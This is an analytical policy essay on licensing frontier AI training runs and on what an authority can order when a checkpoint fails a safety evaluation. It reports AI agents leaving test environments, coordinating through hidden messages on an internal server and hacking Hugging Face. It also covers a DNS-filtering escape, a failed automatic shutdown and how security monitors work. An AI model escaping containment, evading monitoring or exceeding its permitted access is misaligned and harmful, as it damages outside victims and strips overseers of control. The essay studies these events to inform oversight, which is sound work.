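# What a licensing authority should do when an AI model fails a safety evaluation during training

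## Training runs, checkpoints and licences

Under proposed licensing of AI training, a company would need a government's permission before training one of the most capable AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A training run lasts weeks or months, and developers test the model along the way, so a licence also has to specify what happens if a test halfway through shows that the model can do something dangerous, or if the testers cannot tell whether it can. By then the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, the model exists as files that someone could copy, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows the test result.

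### How a run proceeds

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A training run is the computation that sets the weights or substantially improves them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that the weights are random at the start, when the model can do nothing useful.

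Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model processes text from an enormous collection and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training software compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. Developers don't write these abilities in, so they have no list of them beforehand. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its first reason for regulating such models is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and developers can miss them.

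In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks require the model to run code, open files and sometimes connect to a network. During pretraining, the model only predicts text, and its predictions have no effect outside training. A licence that covered only pretraining would therefore miss the stage at which the model starts to act. California's law on frontier AI avoids this gap. Its definition of a frontier model, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and RL towards it.

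Chips fail often in a computation of this size, so developers save the state of the run at intervals, in copies called checkpoints. Each checkpoint holds the model's weights at that moment. The weights are enough for testing, but to resume training from a checkpoint, the company also needs it to hold the running averages that the training software uses to size its adjustments, the position reached in the data, and the settings of the run.

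To test a checkpoint, engineers load a copy of it onto other chips and set it tasks, usually while the training run continues. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. A checkpoint fresh from pretraining tends to continue a text rather than follow an instruction, so testers may have to give it some brief extra training, then tools and many attempts, to get a meaningful score. Testers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the elicitation was. The score also applies to the saved checkpoint, which may be several days of training behind the current model.

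### Dangers before release

The most obvious danger is theft. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a frontier model that was trained on a poorly secured computing cluster. The model can be worth stealing even before training is finished, because a checkpoint from late in the run already works and someone with enough chips could continue the training.

Companies also use unreleased models internally, for instance to write code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning (RL). The post identifies internal use and frontier RL runs as the work the company had considered riskiest. Both can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

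In the summer of 2026, AI models did damage while being tested. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Weeks later, Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked an outside system. A testing contractor had misconfigured its setup and left the model able to reach the internet, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman. A licensing authority's natural reaction to a worrying result is to order more tests. It must also specify where those tests take place, because these models got loose during testing.

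A check at release comes after all of this. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. That may be enough time to find a dangerous capability, but it would not help with a copy that had been stolen or had escaped two months earlier. There is still a strong case for release checks, because misuse by large numbers of customers can only begin at release, and a finished model is easier to test than one still in training. The case for acting during training rests on theft, internal use and escape. When Smith and Anderljung and colleagues were writing, that case was mostly a forecast, but escapes, at least, have since happened.

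### What a licence adds

A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts and that the authority can withdraw. It controls the company mostly through its conditions, which are duties the company must meet. A breach can bring penalties or loss of the licence. Smith proposed, as one condition, that developers carry out rigorous evaluations at regular intervals throughout training and that somebody verify that they did.

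Only a licence, or some other power to give binding orders, lets an outside body decide whether a training run continues after a failed test. Other instruments leave that decision to the company. Under a reporting duty, the company must inform the government but may then carry on. Under a liability rule, it may also carry on but must pay for any harm that follows. This gives it a reason to take care, though a weak one if the possible harm exceeds anything it could pay. A voluntary promise, such as a frontier safety policy (the rules a company publishes for what it will do as its models reach dangerous capabilities), may well commit the company to stop, but the company interprets the promise and can rewrite it.

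Most proposals treat these instruments as successive steps. Anderljung and colleagues started with safety standards, added registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and then turned to enforcement, with one option being to license deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar sequence, in which companies first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. Existing rules are still at the early steps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and international approaches are converging on a duty to implement and publish a safety framework.

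The objections to going higher are mostly about discretion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that excessive burdens could entrench a few dominant companies, and that expertise in machine learning is found in industry and universities rather than in government. These are good reasons to write detailed conditions in advance. They are weaker reasons to have no conditions, because an authority that has to improvise when a model fails an evaluation has more discretion.

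An authority can require a permit at four points. Smith distinguished hardware, training and deployment. *Model Legislation* (2024), a bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, added a separate permit for possessing the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz describes this addition in *RTFB*, his section-by-section reading of the bill. Each permit gives the authority power over a different party once a model has failed a test.

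- A hardware licence binds whoever owns the data centre, often a cloud company rather than the developer. The authority can have the machines stopped even if the developer will not cooperate.
- A training licence binds the developer during the run. Conditions about tests, pauses and restarts belong here.
- A licence to hold weights continues to apply after the chips go quiet, when the dangerous thing is a set of files.
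- A deployment licence lets the authority refuse release. It could also impose requirements retroactively, so that a company which trained carelessly would get no permission to sell, but that penalty arrives when the run is over.

As of December 2026, no country appears to require a licence for a training run. In the United States, the June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of the development or release of models, and an analysis in Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute, existing or new. The government has instead intervened at release, using export controls in June to take two Anthropic models out of public access. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that this and the approvals that followed amount to licensing.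 Proposals to require permission for training, including the one Wilkins (2026) describes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, remain bills. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get permission to train. According to the James Madison Institute, China's government can veto AI products before they reach the public, which is also control over release. Even control over release is unusual. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

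### Three meanings of "failed"

People mean different things when they say a model failed a safety test, and a licence that used "failed" loosely would require the wrong remedy.

A model may fail an evaluation by showing a capability above a set threshold, such as the ability to break into a hardened test network. More testing adds little in this case. The authority should consider whether the company's security is good enough for such a model, which staff may use it, and whether further training would make it too capable for the existing safeguards. Stopping the run leaves the existing checkpoint as capable as before, so the response should cover the model's weights as well as the chips used to train it.

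Testers may instead be unable to rule the capability out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In OpenAI's scheme, "critical" means roughly that the model could attack sophisticated defences on its own, without anyone telling it how. Doubt of this kind can come from a strong but partial result, from tests too easy to separate a capable model from a dangerous one, or from failing to draw out the model's full abilities. The sensible response is to gather more evidence, using harder tests and outside experts, and meanwhile to guard the model as if it had the capability. It is harder to decide how long doubt alone should hold up a training run. The threshold has little force if doubt never delays a run, since firm proof may come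 late, but companies have a reason not to look closely if it always does.

Finally, the model may have misbehaved, for example by leaving its test environment, cheating the grader or attacking someone else's computers. Misbehaviour is about what a model did, not the most it could do, and a model well below every capability threshold can still misbehave. OpenAI dealt with both kinds of problem that summer, but it told Axios that Astra, the model whose capabilities were in doubt, had no part in the Hugging Face hack (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When a model misbehaves, engineers have to cut its access to tools and networks within minutes or hours, keep the logs, and find out whether the cause was a hole in the test environment or something that training had rewarded. A hole needs patching, but if training rewarded the behaviour, more of the same training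 may strengthen it.

Strictly speaking, a model fails an evaluation when the result shows a dangerous capability above a set threshold, or when the developer cannot use the result to rule one out. Misbehaviour by the model is an incident, which can also happen outside testing.

### An invented run

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, at $2 per chip-hour (all the numbers here are invented). The run costs 100,000 × 24 × $2, or $4.8 million, a day and $480 million in total. The company saves and tests a checkpoint every 10 days, and for simplicity the tests take no time. On day 60, the model fails a test. The company has spent $288 million, and the remaining 40 days would cost another $192 million.

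The authority can issue a pause order, an instruction to stop specified training or use of the model until stated conditions are met. A two-week pause costs $67.2 million if the chips stand idle, and much less if the company can move them to other work. The company might have to return to the day-50 checkpoint and abandon the training done since. Such a rollback discards $48 million of computation, or three times as much if the trouble turns out to have begun around day 30. The day-60 weights would still exist, and the authority could quarantine them, letting the company keep them but restricting who may copy, run or alter them. To get the pause lifted, the company submits a restart case, which gives its evidence and argument that training can safely continue.

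It can also appeal and ask for a stay, which would suspend the order during the appeal. With 40 days of training left, a stay could let the run finish before the appeal is decided.

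## What AI companies have promised and done

The most detailed rules in use for stopping a training run are in companies' own frontier safety policies. OpenAI has given such rules their fullest public test. It stopped and restarted training twice between July and October 2026, and published a good deal about both episodes. According to Axios, OpenAI's August announcement may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

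### OpenAI's rule

The first version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and called for dangerous-capability evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute is the computation spent on a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The April 2025 version, whose definitions OpenAI was still using in August 2026, distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate for a Critical model.

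OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

This gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The halt ends when OpenAI has written its own standard, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements, after saying so publicly, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework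 remained the foundation, and it includes practices that OpenAI has promised but the law does not require.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's first stop began with misbehaviour during a test rather than with a capability threshold. OpenAI was measuring how well an internal research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the model's full ability. The model ran as many agents, which are copies that work towards a goal using tools such as a command line.

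OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the warning signs to May. Agents in training runs had started leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

OpenAI then missed two chances to stop. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to halt the run. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package server. They took it offline, blocked the paths they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the public internet through a different flaw. The incident response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were coordinating.

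The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alerts came three days later, and its staff connected them to the intrusion on 20 July, when they and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them then took part in the attack.

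OpenAI took at least nine days to shut everything down. It stopped the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference (running a model) for the research model and for models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more checkpoint from the same family and shut it down too. They also moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. An authority that ordered a company to stop using a model would also face the problem of finding every copy.

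OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have caught the agents earlier. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not applied those tools to this evaluation because it had underestimated the model. This is a problem for any rule that scales precautions to a model's measured capability, because the precautions are needed during the measurement, before the company knows the result.

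### Astra and the August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week RL pause covered its latest models intended for release. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the research workloads (individual training, testing or research jobs) one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some workloads needed only the new controls, while others had to be rebuilt.

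On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused all internal activity involving Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

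OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, so whether it met the framework's requirement to halt depends on how that requirement is read. Some training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is Critical. It could also argue that the framework requires a halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had begun to do so on the day of the announcement. Both readings are reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the reading and judged its own compliance, and no outside body had the power to overrule it.

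By 18 August the general RL pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run so that it could first study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards in smaller-scale training. As it moved paused workloads into more secure environments, it prioritised safety work and alignment work, which tries to make a model behave as its developer intends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said no single event had decided the matter. As 杨 reported, he described an accumulation of research results that showed models improving faster than expected and "misaligned" to varying degrees. A licence condition based on one test score would not have captured that judgement.

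OpenAI also adopted a rule for when to pause an activity after a security alarm. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads.

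### What ended the hold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, disclosed that the large RL run had restarted on 28 August. It also announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold and that the company considered its safeguards good enough for release.

These were three separate decisions, and OpenAI published very different amounts of evidence for them.

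The evidence for the Critical rating is strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in the software browsers use to run web pages' code. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

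For Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is progress on a known failure, but a test built from one incident is limited evidence about the next one. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers. The rollout began within days, as Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September.

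OpenAI's post states that the large run resumed after new safety and security requirements were in place. The run had been put on hold because of its training environment, but the post gives no results from tests of that environment and names no outside party who had checked it.

### The September escape

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run again escaped its restrictions. It was supposed to search for information in an offline copy of the web, without live internet access. Instead, it sent questions to a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, called this the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since it announced improved controls in August.

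Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule from August gave staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm or pause the activity.

OpenAI responded more broadly than it had in July. It stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It promised to keep the pause until it had confirmed the repair and had people attack the system again to look for other gaps (red-teaming). Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation, which referred to a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. That argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet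 and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so OpenAI no longer had a valid argument for continuing.

Three days after announcing this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In August it had promised to revise the Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations, so throughout this period it was operating partly on rules that were not yet in its formal policy.

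OpenAI resumed training in October, four weeks after announcing the September pause. This time the company published more about its reasons. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a fully offline environment and large-scale red-teaming by OpenAI's strongest models. The attacking agents had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had barred internet access and disclosed a flaw in widely used software. By mid-November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

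The October restart was better supported than the August one, because OpenAI had looked for failures and disclosed what it found. But it used its own models in the search and made the final decision itself.

### Anthropic and the problem of pausing alone

Anthropic once promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic would assess a model again once it reached four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. If a model still in pretraining became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training until it was.

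In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The stated reason, quoted by Axios, is that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, "that could result in a world that is less safe." Delay is still possible under Appendix A of version 3.4, but now depends on what competitors are doing.

This is a collective-action argument. Suppose three companies are close to building equally dangerous models and the most careful one stops. The other two still build theirs, either when the careful company would have or a little later, so the public is no safer from misuse. Meanwhile, the careful company loses customers, influence over industry standards, and access to the most capable models for its safety research. A company that promised to stop regardless of what others did would therefore lose its place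 at the frontier to companies that made no such promise. Anthropic's position does not rule out pausing together with other companies, and in June it called for a global pause in AI development.

Critics reply that a commitment to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, usually because of competition. If every company waits for the others to stop first, none will, even if all of them would prefer to. A company is also a poor judge of whether its rivals are careless enough to excuse it from stopping, since it profits from finding that they are.

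The collective-action argument is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. One company's restraint may do little to stop criminals from using powerful models while equivalent models are on sale elsewhere. But if a company's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping those agents helps the victims whatever competitors do. Hugging Face, for example, would have been better off if OpenAI had stopped its evaluation on 27 June.

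OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and paused its largest run for longer, but still released Astra in early September. These pauses are some evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks and remain competitive. They don't show whether it could do so after a six-month pause, which is the case Anthropic's argument concerns.

A licence partly solves this problem because it binds every developer under the authority's jurisdiction. The careful company no longer falls behind domestic rivals that made no promise, though it may still fall behind foreign ones.

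### Google DeepMind and the shared pattern

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds intended to give warning before a model reaches those levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must prepare a response plan, which internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve. Under the February 2025 version, the plan may include pausing release or further development until adequate safeguards are ready, but the framework does not require a pause.

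An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found more agreement than exists now. All three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. They typically provided for tests during training and before and after deployment. They were vaguer about accountability, where the companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The policies also allowed for revision as the companies learned more, and Anthropic has since revised its policy to remove its unilateral commitment to pause.

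### What a licence could copy

The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these measures for someone drafting a licence. An unexplained alarm stops the activity, so whoever wants to continue has to explain it. The rule would probably have stopped the evaluation in June, when responders saw that the agents were misusing the server but decided to let them continue. Its weakness, as events in September showed, is that detecting a problem doesn't help if the shutdown fails. A licence could require the developer to demonstrate a working shutdown before the run and at intervals during it.

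The monitoring behind the rule is expensive but affordable. In the previous section's hypothetical training run, computation costs $4.8 million a day. If half of that paid for inference that needed monitoring, the monitoring would add $480,000 a day at OpenAI's figure of 20%. Over 100 days that comes to $48 million, which is less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for two weeks.

OpenAI's practice of clearing workloads one by one is also worth copying, because a total freeze would block the safety work needed to end the freeze. But somebody has to decide what counts as safety work, and a company under a pause order has an obvious reason to define it broadly.

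The companies' old testing intervals are less suitable. Suppose the invented run uses four times the effective compute of the company's last tested model, at a steady rate. Anthropic's fourfold rule from 2024 would then require a new assessment on day 100, when the run ends, and the six-month limit would not apply in time. OpenAI's doubling rule from 2023 would require tests on day 50 and day 100. Neither rule would have required the test that the model failed on day 60. Rules like these compare one model with the next, but a licence that governs a run in progress needs more frequent tests.

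A licence could also base its stopping rule on the safety case. OpenAI had written down the assumption that its model could not reach the live internet, so it had a clear reason to stop when that assumption failed. A developer could list the assumptions on which its permission to train depends, and the licence could require it to stop when any of them fails. This would cover misbehaviour as well as dangerous capability, and the authority would not have to foresee every kind of failure. It would depend on developers listing the assumptions that matter, including ones they may not realise they are making.

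None of these policies includes an outside decision-maker that a licence could adopt. OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal group. Google DeepMind sends response plans to its own councils. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to help oversee the company. These arrangements may work well when bad news reaches the company's leaders. In June it didn't reach them, and whoever was on call made the decision to keep going.

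Outside checking has depended on the company's goodwill. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing broader datasets, which greatly strengthened the investigation, but OpenAI could have refused. Outsiders without such access have had to rely on traces on the internet. In September the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th of that month, as Kahn reported.

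Companies can also rewrite their own policies. OpenAI made its requirements stricter in the middle of Astra's development, while Anthropic weakened a commitment in February. A company needs to be able to add safeguards without waiting for permission, since new dangers appear during a run. A licence could therefore hold the developer to the policy in force when the run begins, let it tighten that policy at any time, and require the authority's approval before it loosens it. Some changes will be hard to classify. Replacing human review with automated monitoring, for example, might catch more problems or fewer, and the authority would need evidence to tell which.

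## Powers governments have and powers proposed for them

Company policies leave the decision to stop with the company. The European Union and the United States can overrule the company in some circumstances, but legislators wrote most of the relevant powers for products on sale or goods crossing a border. A model that fails a test on day 60 of a 100-day training run is not yet on sale and is not crossing a border. Whether a power applies before release therefore matters as much as how drastic an order it allows. Who gives the order also matters, because a president, a regulator and a court act on different evidence and at different speeds.

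### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the broadest enforcement powers now in force over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026 and acts through its AI Office. National governments cannot use them.

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer.
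- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or when the office is investigating a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
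- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer risks a fine if it breaches its duties, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a measure under Article 93.

For a developer with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But the strongest measures in Article 93 do little about a model still in training, because a company cannot withdraw a model it has not yet put on the market. An order to reduce a systemic risk might include a pause in training, though the article does not mention one. The Commission could also secure a pause by agreement. Before imposing a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments, such as pausing a training run, the Commission can make them binding.

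Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff. But a power to demand information helps only if officials know there is something to ask about. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web about the attack on Hugging Face: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

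### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Read literally, it therefore does not cover a dangerous-capability evaluation that a company runs on an unreleased checkpoint, whatever the result.

In September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) quoted opponents of that reading. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, argued that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. Another expert argued that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when the public gets access to the model.

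The Act's text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The duty to notify the Commission of such a model can also arise before training ends. The attack on Hugging Face was not limited to unreleased models. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family OpenAI had begun releasing in June, as one of the two models that broke out. The exception for real-world testing is less helpful, because the Act defines such testing as a trial meant to gather data outside the laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to leave it.

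So the Commission has a plausible case when a model escapes the test network. Its case is much weaker when a model only gets an alarming score, because if a checkpoint crosses a capability threshold but never leaves the network, the exclusion probably covers everything the company has done with it.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported on 31 July that officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. By mid-October the matter had become the first test of the Act's enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). In early December, Yicai's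 *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) cited reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The companies may also raise the question of timing, because they disclosed these attacks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the duties themselves had applied for almost a year.

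### Export controls and voluntary promises in the United States

The American government has gone further than the Commission in practice, with less legal authority. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for the voluntary framework for early access, President Trump directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models the framework would cover. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

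Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them from public access until 1 July. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends specified goods, software or technology abroad, or gives certain technology to foreign nationals inside the country. A company that offers a model over the internet can't easily be sure that every user is American, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too.

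OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of releasing it widely as planned. In July the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing because the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public can have it. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached a similar conclusion. In early August the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" and declined to publish it.

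The comparison with licensing is fair for the release of models, because developers ask and the government decides. But a company applying for an ordinary licence can read the conditions, knows roughly when to expect an answer and can challenge a refusal, whereas a developer asking to release a model has to guess what would satisfy the government.

The episode is weak evidence that the government could stop a training run in the same way. Export controls might disrupt one, for instance by keeping foreign engineers away from the weights or by restricting the use of data centres abroad. A run in an American data centre, with American staff and no outside users, may involve no export at all. Other statutes have their own gaps:

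| Existing US statute | How it might support a stop order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | A domestic run may have no foreign party |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which might include chips | Congress wrote it to get things produced, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
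| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, including disclosure of secret nuclear weapons data | It would help only with nuclear dangers |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | A hacking victim can sue for damages and an injunction | The victim must show intent, which is hard when an AI agent acted against instructions |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | The commission can seek an injunction against unfair business practices | It must show a likely and substantial injury to consumers, who have no access to an unreleased model |

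A president might still try one of these, and a company might comply before challenging it in court. If the company sued, it could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of major economic and political significance under an old statute.

The administration has also obtained voluntary commitments from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor could learn of a failed evaluation during a training run, but meeting these deadlines would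 not give the auditor or the government any power to halt the run.

### Salvador's training authorisation

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes in unusual detail how a regulator could have that power. It proposes an AI equivalent of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with a process adapted from the one the FAA uses to approve new aircraft designs. A developer would need the agency's approval to move from each stage to the next.

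It starts by consulting the agency informally and reporting how much computation it plans to use. Small projects leave the process here. For a large one, the agency sets up a board of its own officials and independent experts, and the developer applies for a Training Authorization. The application has five parts:

1. full details of the model, its training data and the planned release
2. a timeline showing how much computation each stage of training will use
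3. predictions of how well the model will perform at successive checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each
4. safety measures for the run, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one predicted
5. evidence that the data centres, and anywhere else the company will keep the model, are secure enough.

The board checks the application, using inspections and outside experts where it needs them. If it approves, training may begin.

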